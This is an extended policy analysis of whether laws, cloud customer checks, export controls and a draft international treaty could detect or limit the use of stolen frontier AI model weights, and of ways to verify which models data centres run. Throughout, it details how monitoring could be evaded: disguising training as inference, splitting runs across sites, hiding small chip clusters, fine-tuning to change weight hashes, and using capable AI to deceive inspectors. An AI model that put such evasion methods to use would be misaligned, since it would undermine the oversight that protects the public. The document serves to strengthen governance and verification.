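California's legislators wrote their transparency law for companies, so it is unfair to fault the drafting because thieves escape it. A foreign intelligence service would ignore any duty to publish a safety report. Other laws deal with theft, including the US Economic Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to steal a trade secret or to knowingly buy or possess a stolen one. An American company or reseller caught with stolen weights could face prosecution regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

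The stronger defence of thresholds is that they identify the developers whom thieves are most likely to target and make them responsible for security. In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must ensure adequate cybersecurity, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes as protection "against theft and misuse". The duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Commission considers a model's life to begin when its main training run starts. Good security could prevent thefts that a compute register would not reveal.

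This benefit gives the EU a reason to be careful about raising its old threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may no longer be at the frontier, but someone may still want to steal it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the model's provider could lose its security duty along with its other duties, unless the model qualified on other grounds.

The American duties are weaker. Laws in California and New York require large developers to describe their practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", and then to follow their own plans. Covering unreleased models is useful because they may be the ones most worth stealing. But neither law sets a minimum standard of protection, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue need not publish a security plan, even if it has raised enough money from investors to train a frontier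 model.

The reporting rules are weaker still, because California and New York count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a foreign state has stolen its weights therefore has no duty to report the theft under that provision if no one was hurt. If someone was, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stronger, since companies that sign it agree to report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of them.

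New York could close part of the gap without another statute, because its new AI office may consider additional reporting requirements. California's route is less direct. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

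## Customer checks by cloud providers

States and companies that lack chips can rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These providers know something about every customer, including those who have never trained a model, so they might notice a thief who does too little training to reach a monitoring threshold. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have used this information, but it focused mostly on training.

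### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau was acting on two presidential orders. The first, issued on 19 January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators catch up. The second, Executive Order 14110, added AI training to the concerns.

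The rule would have applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources, including rented AI chips, on which customers can run software they choose. These companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers carry out similar checks, but the rule would not have covered foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have had to do the same for anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the account closed. They would not have had to verify American customers, so a domestic company running stolen weights would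 have faced no identity check under the rule.

The training report had a narrower trigger. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Being aware of a high probability of this would have counted as knowledge. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip. It would also have covered any unauthorised access to model weights in the previous four years, so Commerce might have learned of a theft that the victim had already discovered.

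The proposal set no FLOP threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as AI advanced. The proposal defined training broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Fine-tuning fits that definition, but inference does not, because running a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. The bureau's commentary mentions customers "obtaining or using" a large model at one point, but the rule itself requires reports only on training.

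Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. The training report lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The customer checks rested mainly on the 2021 order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, so Commerce could still have finalized that part of the rule.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

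In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what providers already record by reading the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewing six of them. The first three columns below summarise their findings, and the last applies them to a stolen model.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? | What it shows about a stolen model |
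|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Yes | Often | Who is renting the chips |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | Roughly how many copies could run |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in speed | That the job is probably inference |
| Activity of chips and memory | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed | Better evidence of the same |
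| Code, data and weights | No | Not applicable | Which model it is |

A large training run has a distinctive pattern. Heim and colleagues expected a run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the internet. Inference should look different. Each copy of a model needs only one or a few servers, so distant machines exchange less data, and requests arrive from outside. The chips also spend more of their time fetching weights from memory. A commercial service is busier at some hours than others, although a thief's automated researchers might run steadily day and night.

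Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, but the experiments they cite are only indirect evidence. The 95% accuracy they report is for sorting AI jobs among ten model designs, using data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error brings an innocent customer to a regulator's attention. Jobs would be harder to classify if customers disguised them. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported better detection odds from power-reading simulations, but those also concern detecting training.

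A cloud provider's billing records may be enough to show that a customer could not have done a frontier training run. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours used and the speed of each chip gives an upper limit on any job the customer could have run, a calculation that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A customer with 2,000 H100s would need four years, so the provider could rule out a recent frontier training run without knowing anything about the customer's software. However, this check would also clear a customer using stolen weights, because that customer hasn't trained a frontier model.

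### A customer who only runs the model

Suppose a foreign agency rents the worked example's 2,000 H100s from an American provider, uploads the stolen weights and runs them. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have had to identify the agency and its owners. The provider's traffic meter would also have recorded the upload of about 200 gigabytes, but customers routinely upload datasets and open models of that size. The provider would not have had to file a training report with Commerce, because no training took place.

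The identity check is most useful against a customer the authorities already suspect. Some commenters on an early version of the rule doubted that it would stop skilled hackers, who know how to get past such checks. Heim and colleagues think identification is feasible but suggest that a well-resourced customer hiding its identity may call for the kind of deeper investigation that banks do on risky clients. An intelligence service is that kind of customer. The records could be more useful afterwards. If an ally learned of the theft a year later, investigators could search the records for customers who had rented a suitable number of chips at the time.

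The provider would have had to report a customer for fine-tuning the stolen model if it knew about the fine-tuning and the model met Commerce's technical conditions. But the provider cannot see the customer's code. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could fine-tune the model on a billion tokens in under half an hour, and a job that short would hardly stand out.

A third part of the proposal would have let Commerce ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons with a pattern of using American servers in cyberattacks, for up to a year at a time. This power did not depend on the customer training a model, so a thief who ran a stolen model on rented chips as part of a hacking programme could have lost access to them.

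### Later rules on remote access

Since 2024, American policy has shifted towards controlling who uses the chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, reports that the House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that several tougher proposals are before the Senate. The milder Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). These reports could cover inference, but only if the provider already suspects misuse.

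The Commerce Department has meanwhile attached customer checks to chip sales. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it has considered applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case since 15 January 2026. Under one condition in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. This would do little against theft by the Chinese state, because the company doing the screening may be in China, and Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence work.

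The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is the newest measure and the most relevant to a stolen model. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

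Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s, since each H100 counts for about 15,800 units (989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits per number).

The bureau says it is concerned about compute for "training or running" advanced models, so a thief's fleet counts even if it never trains anything. The worked example uses 2,000 H100s, which is well over the limit. With very efficient software, it would need fewer than 700 and fall just below the limit. The national cyber programme, at 200, is far below it. Above the limit, officials would look at who is getting the compute, but this wouldn't tell them where the customer's weights came from.

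The new rule applies to chips sent or transferred abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered. It also formally rescinds the January 2025 framework, including its export category for model weights. Commerce now has a control on renting the chips that could run a stolen model, but no longer has a specific control on sending the weights abroad.

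### A state with its own data centres

A state that uses its own chips has no cloud account, so the 2024 proposal would not have affected it. The new rule affects such a state only if it also wants to rent computing power.

Many states capable of stealing frontier weights could find 2,000 chips at home, and they would have good reason to use them rather than rent from an American provider. The provider would hold the stolen weights and could cut off access or comply with a court order. It might also be a close partner of the victim, as Microsoft is of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are of Anthropic. A state that preferred to rent could use a domestic provider. Heim and colleagues list the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent among the world's largest cloud providers.

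Order 14110 required reports on data centres as well as customers, but the data centre reports covered only clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or fifty times the fleet in the worked example. The purpose was to map large clusters in the United States.

Heim and colleagues consider international adoption of customer checks essential, because customers can otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Wider adoption would help against criminals and states that have to rent computing power abroad. It would help much less against a government running the stolen model at home, since that government's own companies would be responsible for reporting it.

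### Reporting large inference customers

Commerce could extend the 2024 reporting duty to customers who run models on a large scale, but it would be difficult to decide what scale should trigger the duty. The table is based on a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold | Annual rent | Smallest use in the worked example that it catches | Most customers it could catch worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s | $35 million | The fleet of 10,000 copies, barely | 10,000 |
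| 500 H100s | $9 million | The same fleet with efficient software | 40,000 |
| 200 H100s | $3.5 million | The national cyber programme | 100,000 |
| 16 H100s | $280,000 | The specialist team | 1.3 million |

The last column divides the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted by each threshold, as if every chip in the world were rented out in blocks of exactly that size. The true numbers must be far lower, because a few companies own most of the chips and use many of them themselves. Counting each newer chip as several H100s would raise these upper limits, perhaps two- or threefold. Nobody seems to have published a count of cloud customers by size. A reasonable guess is hundreds or a few thousand customers that spend $9 million a year on chips for inference, among them AI start-ups, banks and software companies.

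A threshold of 500 H100s looks like the best of these options. It would catch the fleet even if the thief's software is good, and an agency could plausibly investigate every foreign customer above it. A threshold low enough to catch the specialist team would produce more reports on ordinary firms than the agency could handle.

The reports would still not identify a stolen model, because many legitimate customers run open models or their own, and from outside their use looks the same as a thief's. If providers reported 1,000 customers and misclassified 5% of them, the agency would have 50 mistaken files and perhaps one thief. It would have to ask all the customers which model they were running and find a way to check the answers. Heim and colleagues see promise in confidential computing, which lets a customer use hardware to prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, but developers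 had yet to validate such proofs in ordinary commercial use.

Privacy matters more for inference than for training, because hospitals and law firms use inference to process their clients' files. Heim and colleagues reply that providers don't need to see those files. Providers already record chip counts and hours for billing, and they could limit their reports to cases where they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a good answer for the basic records, but a weaker one for detailed readings of chip activity, which Heim and colleagues concede might expose something about a customer's data. Chip-hours can also reveal how fast a business is growing, which customers may not want a regulator to have on record.

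Companies also worry about cost. Most commenters on the early version of the 2024 rule expected it to burden providers, and some warned that its power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to non-American companies. The bureau responded by letting providers fit their checks to their size and risks, offering exemptions to those with good safeguards against abuse, and dropping the idea of collecting national identity numbers. Heim and colleagues add that very few customers train frontier models, so few would face extra checks.

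That last reply is weaker for inference. There are many more large inference customers, and they can leave more easily, since a foreign provider with 500 spare H100s is much easier to find than one with 30,000. The November rule partly solves this because it applies to American chips wherever they are. A customer from a listed country who moves to a Malaysian provider is still using American technology, and the provider may still need a licence to supply it.

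## A treaty that caps training and counts chips

Cloud rules can do little about a government that runs a stolen model on its own chips. A treaty might do more, because governments could agree to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafts such a treaty in full. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI models.

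A stolen model will often be one of those existing models, so the treaty's effectiveness against theft depends largely on its rules for them.

### What the draft bans and allows

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The training run in the worked example was 24 times that limit. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission.

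The draft treaty sets a separate limit for existing models. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so they consider it impossible to stop people from using them. They think governments could stop people from changing the models much, and the draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a pre-treaty model further.

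| Activity | Rule | Time to reach the limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 73 days |
| Any other training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval | 7 days |
| Running an existing model | Allowed | No limit |

These times assume that the chips run in an 8-bit number format at half their maximum speed. They help explain why the draft requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. A cluster at the limit can stay outside because it would need two years to break the main ban.

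Members would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into declared facilities, although the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years, according to an appendix. Treaty officials would track new chips from the factory onward, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

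The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed cap would become less effective over time if research continued. To enforce the restriction, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

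### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors could check a limit on training. The first step is to find the chips. Governments declare their data centres, and inspectors visit to count the chips and check a random sample against the register. Cameras can then show whether anyone removes or swaps chips.

Inspectors next set aside the sites that could not support a large training run, such as those with very few AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can rule out many sites this way, because a state could spread a single run across several smaller ones. Even if splitting a run across 20 sites cost 30% more, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

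At the remaining sites, operators log what their chips do. Inspectors can test the logs by re-running samples of the work, or classify jobs from outside by measuring power use, traffic between chips and how busy the chips are. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of the chips' capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator could then make training look like inference on that measure by running it at half speed, and a state might accept the delay.

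They suggest letting inspectors briefly read the operator's code while recording the power and traffic of a permitted job. Afterwards, inspectors would need to see the code again only if the readings differed from that record. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language 2026 version of the same report, still describes such indirect methods as difficult to make robust against cheating.

Finally, in compute accounting, the operator adds up the chip-days that inspectors have verified and argues that too few unverified ones remain for a banned run. A low cap makes this demanding. At the speed assumed above, a single H100 would take about 11,700 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A site with 20,000 H100s has 1.8 million chip-days every 90 days, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.3% of them.

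The logs may also understate the work done. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The difference would be enough for five runs at the draft treaty's limit.

### A stolen model in a declared data centre

Suppose the same site runs the worked example's stolen model on 2,000 of its chips. Over 90 days, those chips use 180,000 chip-days, about 15 times what the operator may leave unexplained. But the operator can explain this use truthfully, because the chips are running an existing model, which the draft allows.

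Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They accept this weakness because the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. MIRI thinks it may be possible to monitor every copy of a model if developers can protect the weights from theft, but such monitoring does not help once someone has stolen them.

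### Chips that nobody has declared

The draft does much more to limit a thief who avoids declared facilities. If the chip count is complete, no undeclared cluster can have more than 16 H100-equivalents, enough for about 80 copies of the example model. The memory limit is meant to prevent covert training across several sites, but it also makes the largest stolen models harder to fit.

However, the draft sets no limit on the number of small clusters in a country. This matters less for training, because the chips have to work together and the draft counts chips networked for a shared job as one cluster. But copies of a finished model can run separately on many small clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues considered registering every loose chip and every sale, but left this out partly because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered. The case for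 full registration is stronger if the treaty is also meant to limit the use of stolen models.

Enforcing the low training cap already requires a very thorough search, because about 130 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors who could rule out a hidden group that small could also rule out the fleet of 2,000 chips and even the national cyber programme's 200. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could miss a hundred times as many chips and still enforce the cap, so the treaty would do much less to limit theft.

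Inspectors probably could not search this well. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, the authors expect smaller clusters to be harder to find, and they think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The fleet in the example would need only 0.2% to 2% of those.

A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and if the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the draft lets members act on credible evidence of their own. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. That is far below the roughly 330 random inspections needed to find the 2,000-chip fleet by Parshall's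 method, so a member would need good intelligence before making a request.

### Theft before the treaty and during it

A state that expects such a treaty has a strong reason to steal a frontier model before the treaty takes effect. A stolen model normally falls behind as developers train stronger ones, but if the treaty halts that training, the best models from before it might remain the best in the world for decades.

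The limits on research help preserve the stolen model's value. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold annual rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match the example model in about three years, and a model that took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in about six and a half. Successful limits would delay both dates, perhaps indefinitely.

A halt also gives defenders time to study a fixed set of models and prepare for what they can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that new prompting methods, which do not count as training, might still make an old AI perform much better.

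The draft's preparations for the treaty focus on chips. Before it took effect, intelligence services would begin locating large clusters in other countries, but they would not inventory models in a similar way. In one possible lead-up to the treaty, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would describe each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but would not include its weights. A country that had stolen a model would have to report it, in which case the victim might recognise it, or omit it and risk exposure.

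Once the treaty is in force, the old frontier models remain the most valuable targets, because developers will still be running them. The draft's protections for weights mostly concern newer and smaller models. The technical body can demand copies of any model from a monitored run, and it must keep them secure. One article bars members from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. Negotiators would need to make clear that this information does not include weights.

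Verification could itself create opportunities for theft. The draft allows members to check on one another through cyber operations, among other means, provided they respect international law. Scher and Thiergart mention stealing a rival's model as a way to evaluate it when no secure method is available. An intelligence service that copied a model to evaluate it could keep the copy.

A country outside the treaty would have trouble buying the chips to run a stolen model, but the draft does not stop it from renting chips in member countries. Inspectors would check that the rented chips were not doing banned training. The paper mentions a possible ban on renting to non-members, which would be worth adding if theft is a concern.

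### Leaving with the weights

One concern behind the draft is breakout, an attempt by one party to build superintelligence before the others can stop it. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, it must give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. The withdrawal article does not mention weights. A rule requiring their deletion would be hard to enforce because officials, who can watch a chip being destroyed, cannot confirm that a state has deleted its last copy of a file.

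If the departing state gives up its large clusters, its stockpiled weights are of limited use, because it could run them on small clusters for specialist teams but would struggle to support a large research programme. The draft also requires the state to help certify that it will be unable to deploy any system above the treaty's thresholds. Officials could not honestly certify this even if no one had stolen any weights, because the freely available model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its roughly 120 billion parameters fit easily on 16 H100s.

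A state that leaves the treaty but keeps its data centres is more dangerous. The paper cites North Korea, which withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If a departing state has 20,000 H100s running at the speed assumed in the worked example, stealing the example model saves it 35 days of training, and stealing a model that took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train saves it 4.8 years. With either model, it could pass the treaty's limit on further training in about three and a half hours.

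The other members might therefore have much less time to respond than they expected. If they estimate breakout time from the departing state's chips and known models, they will overestimate that time whenever the state has secretly stolen a better model. They would be safer assuming that the state has the best model it could plausibly have stolen. This matters most for countries with many chips but no frontier developer, since the United States and China would have strong models of their own.

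Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. These would also limit breakout with stolen weights. Destroying all AI chips and the means of making them would go further. Scher and colleagues think a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and stolen weights would shorten that period very little.

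### Would the plan be enough?

In November 2025, the authors wrote that their plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today", and the 2026 conference version repeats this claim. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that new development methods could weaken it.

Theft does not automatically undermine their claim, because a spy agency could use a stolen model to analyse documents without building superintelligence. The danger is greater if the model can do much of the work of developing a better one. The authors say that once such a model exists, governments must control inference as well as training, and that this would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. A treaty signed now would have to account for the models of December 2026, which are considerably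 stronger than those of August 2025, so their case for leaving inference largely unchecked is weaker.

Automated researchers would also weaken the limits on research. Interviews and employment records can help inspectors track human experts, but not copies of a model. A thief could use these copies to look for more efficient training methods and save the results for a breakout. Some ideas would need large experiments, which inspectors might notice, but training runs below 10^22 FLOP require no approval.

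A capable stolen model could also help its holder deceive inspectors. Scher and Thiergart write that security planners picture a top state cyber operation as about 1,000 people working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that with AI systems as capable as human experts, the operation might involve something more like 100,000 AIs. They expect many of the verification methods they describe to fail against such an opponent, although inspectors could use AI to strengthen some of them.

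The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking a model's training FLOP, or the share of compute that goes to training, will probably not be enough to prevent covert development or deployment. Neither figure shows which model a data centre is running or what the model is being used for. The draft proposes recording evidence of every job and keeping it at the site. The other side would receive only hashes, short codes that would reveal any later change to the records. Inspectors could then choose jobs at random and have the evidence examined in a secure environment.

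This system is still a design, and its author invites readers to find mistakes in it. But the criticism is right about theft, because totals cannot distinguish a stolen model from any other existing model. The treaty's technical body could adopt the proposal without amending the draft, which already lets it require operators to declare their workloads and re-run some of them. Members would also have to agree on who may run each model. Under the present draft, running an American company's pre-treaty model in a Chinese data centre would not be a violation, even if inspectors could prove it was happening.

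## Declared models and monitored deployment

A treaty could cover the use of existing models as well as new training by requiring operators to declare which models they run and letting inspectors check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues set out how states might verify that large-scale AI development and deployment follow agreed rules on models, data and code. For example, a rule might require a company to test whether a powerful model helps people build weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely.

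Inspectors could not check deployment by testing only a country's public AI products, because a state may use a model only inside its own agencies. They could also learn little from a model's answers about how it was trained.

Baker and colleagues base their proposal on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They limit it to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. The 2,000-chip fleet in the worked example is at the bottom of that range, and the national cyber programme's 200 chips are well below it. They add that starting at hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical, because frontier development is approaching that size. A cut-off chosen to match frontier training would miss most uses of a stolen model, including even the public service in the worked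 example, which needed 47,000 chips.

### Six layers of checks

Under this proposal, inspectors must confirm that operators described their work accurately, that the work followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large data centres are missing from the declarations. The system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat has to defeat only one.

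Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to carry out all four tasks. The last column of the table shows how each layer applies to a stolen model.

| Layer | How it works | What it could reveal about a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the models, data and code they ran | Which weights the chips were running |
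| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Work that does not fit the declared model |
| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters show how hard chips are working, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | A large amount of unexplained use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to inspectors in private | A false account of who developed the model |
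| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Supposed developers who cannot explain their work |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The theft itself |

The three technical layers need a lot more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until that research is done. States could set up the other three layers much sooner, but it is unclear how well those would work against a small, loyal team.

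### Keeping a register of models

The central tool for checking deployment is a register of the models that operators are allowed to run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would require approval before any deployment, including purely internal use. Combining its design with Baker and colleagues' gives a procedure like this:

1. The operator gives the verifier a hash of the model's weights, which serves as a fingerprint without revealing them.
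2. While the model runs, the operator logs its inputs and outputs, and network taps send the verifier hashes of the traffic.
3. The verifier picks entries from the log at random.
4. The operator loads the weights and the chosen inputs onto a small cluster that both sides trust. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the room.
5. The cluster checks the weights against the registered hash, runs the inputs again and compares the results with the log. The verifier learns little more than whether they match.

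Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the log entries are false, re-running 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the verifier has to re-run about 30,000 for the same chance. Re-running entries cannot find jobs that the operator left out of the log, so the verifier also has to look for unexplained chip-hours, as under a training treaty.

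### When the same model gives different answers

A model given the same input twice may produce different outputs, which complicates the comparison in step 5. Some of this variation is deliberate, since AI services usually choose each token partly at random. The operator therefore has to record the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

The rest comes mostly from rounding. Suppose a chip kept only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. But adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would then round to 101. Real chips keep more digits but do far more additions, and the order of those additions can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

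One customer's request can also affect the answer to another's in models that send each token through only part of the network. If one part is busy, the software may send a token to a different part.

The verifier can deal with this by recreating the original conditions, including the seed and the whole batch of requests. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), many fast inference systems already repeat their results exactly if the hardware, low-level software and batch size stay the same. Operators could also convert a model's weights and calculations to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Baker and colleagues think fixes like these could make inference exactly repeatable.

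Otherwise, the verifier has to accept small differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to estimate how much variation is normal and tests its method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. A small allowance should not make it much harder to detect that an operator swapped one model for another, because two separately trained models will disagree far more often than rounding can explain. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the declared model would be harder to distinguish.

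### A record of where the weights came from

Even a perfect match shows only that the operator ran the weights it registered. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops cryptographic proofs of inference, notes that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". If the operator also registered the model, someone else still has to check what the model is. A thief could register stolen weights, keep an accurate log and pass every re-run.

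*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a record called a training transcript. It contains the training settings, the data in the order the developer used it, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Together these should show that the declared data and code produced the final weights.

The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them on the trusted cluster. Rounding differences build up during training, so the repeated segment only has to end close to the recorded checkpoint:

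‖W′ − W‖ < ε

Here W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the result of repeating the segment, and ε is a small allowance that depends on the normal variation and the segment's length. Repeating a few segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run.

Producing a transcript requires the developer's training records, which a thief who copied only the final weights does not have. A register would therefore expose stolen weights if it required a valid transcript, but not if it accepted any fingerprint.

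Shavit did not propose transcripts for this purpose and treats the spread of copied models as a separate problem. But the technique behind them, proof of learning, was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. It is supposed to defeat someone who has the final weights, and perhaps the training data, but did not do the training, which is almost exactly a thief's position. The problem Shavit addresses is harder, because a developer that broke a training rule can use the true transcript to fake another.

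Catching a thief should be easier, but it is also unsolved. Other researchers have produced false transcripts that pass the original proof-of-learning test, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work. Baker and colleagues list extra checks, such as whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized the data it was just trained on. These checks make a false transcript harder to construct but do not rule one out.

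Records made during training would be stronger evidence. Shavit proposes that each chip save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days in the paper's calculations. The training run in the worked example took 700,000 chip-days, so it would have left about 70,000 hashes. A thief who claimed to have done that run would have to explain having none. *A system overview* would similarly make developers commit to their checkpoints and training data during training.

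Neither safeguard helps with models that developers trained before monitoring began. Many honest operators would also have no transcript, because they run open models or license someone else's. A sensible rule would accept a public release or the developer's confirmation of a licence instead. For old models with no such evidence, negotiators would have to choose between banning some honest operators' models and accepting some stolen ones.

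Baker and colleagues suggest that any model used for large-scale inference should have "a declared training history", which is close to a provenance rule. They list it in a long table of possible checks against false records and do not discuss it as a test for theft. It could serve as a test for theft only if inspectors verified the history.

### What a thief would face

A state could register the stolen model as its own. If the register requires only a hash of the weights, the thief has broken no rule that inspectors can check. If the real developer has registered the same file, the matching hashes will reveal the copy, but any fine-tuning by the thief will change the hash. The trusted cluster could compare the weights themselves, since a lightly fine-tuned model stays close to the original. Developers would then have to bring their most valuable models to a facility they share with their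 rivals, and some would refuse.

A transcript requirement would help much more, unless the thief also stole the training records. In that case, an earlier registration by the developer would be good evidence of who trained the model, but an unreleased model from a country outside the treaty might not have one.

Interviews could help too. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini. A state that claims to have built a comparable model should be able to produce a team that can explain how. A country with no serious AI industry would find this hard to fake, but China, for example, has plenty of people who have trained large models.

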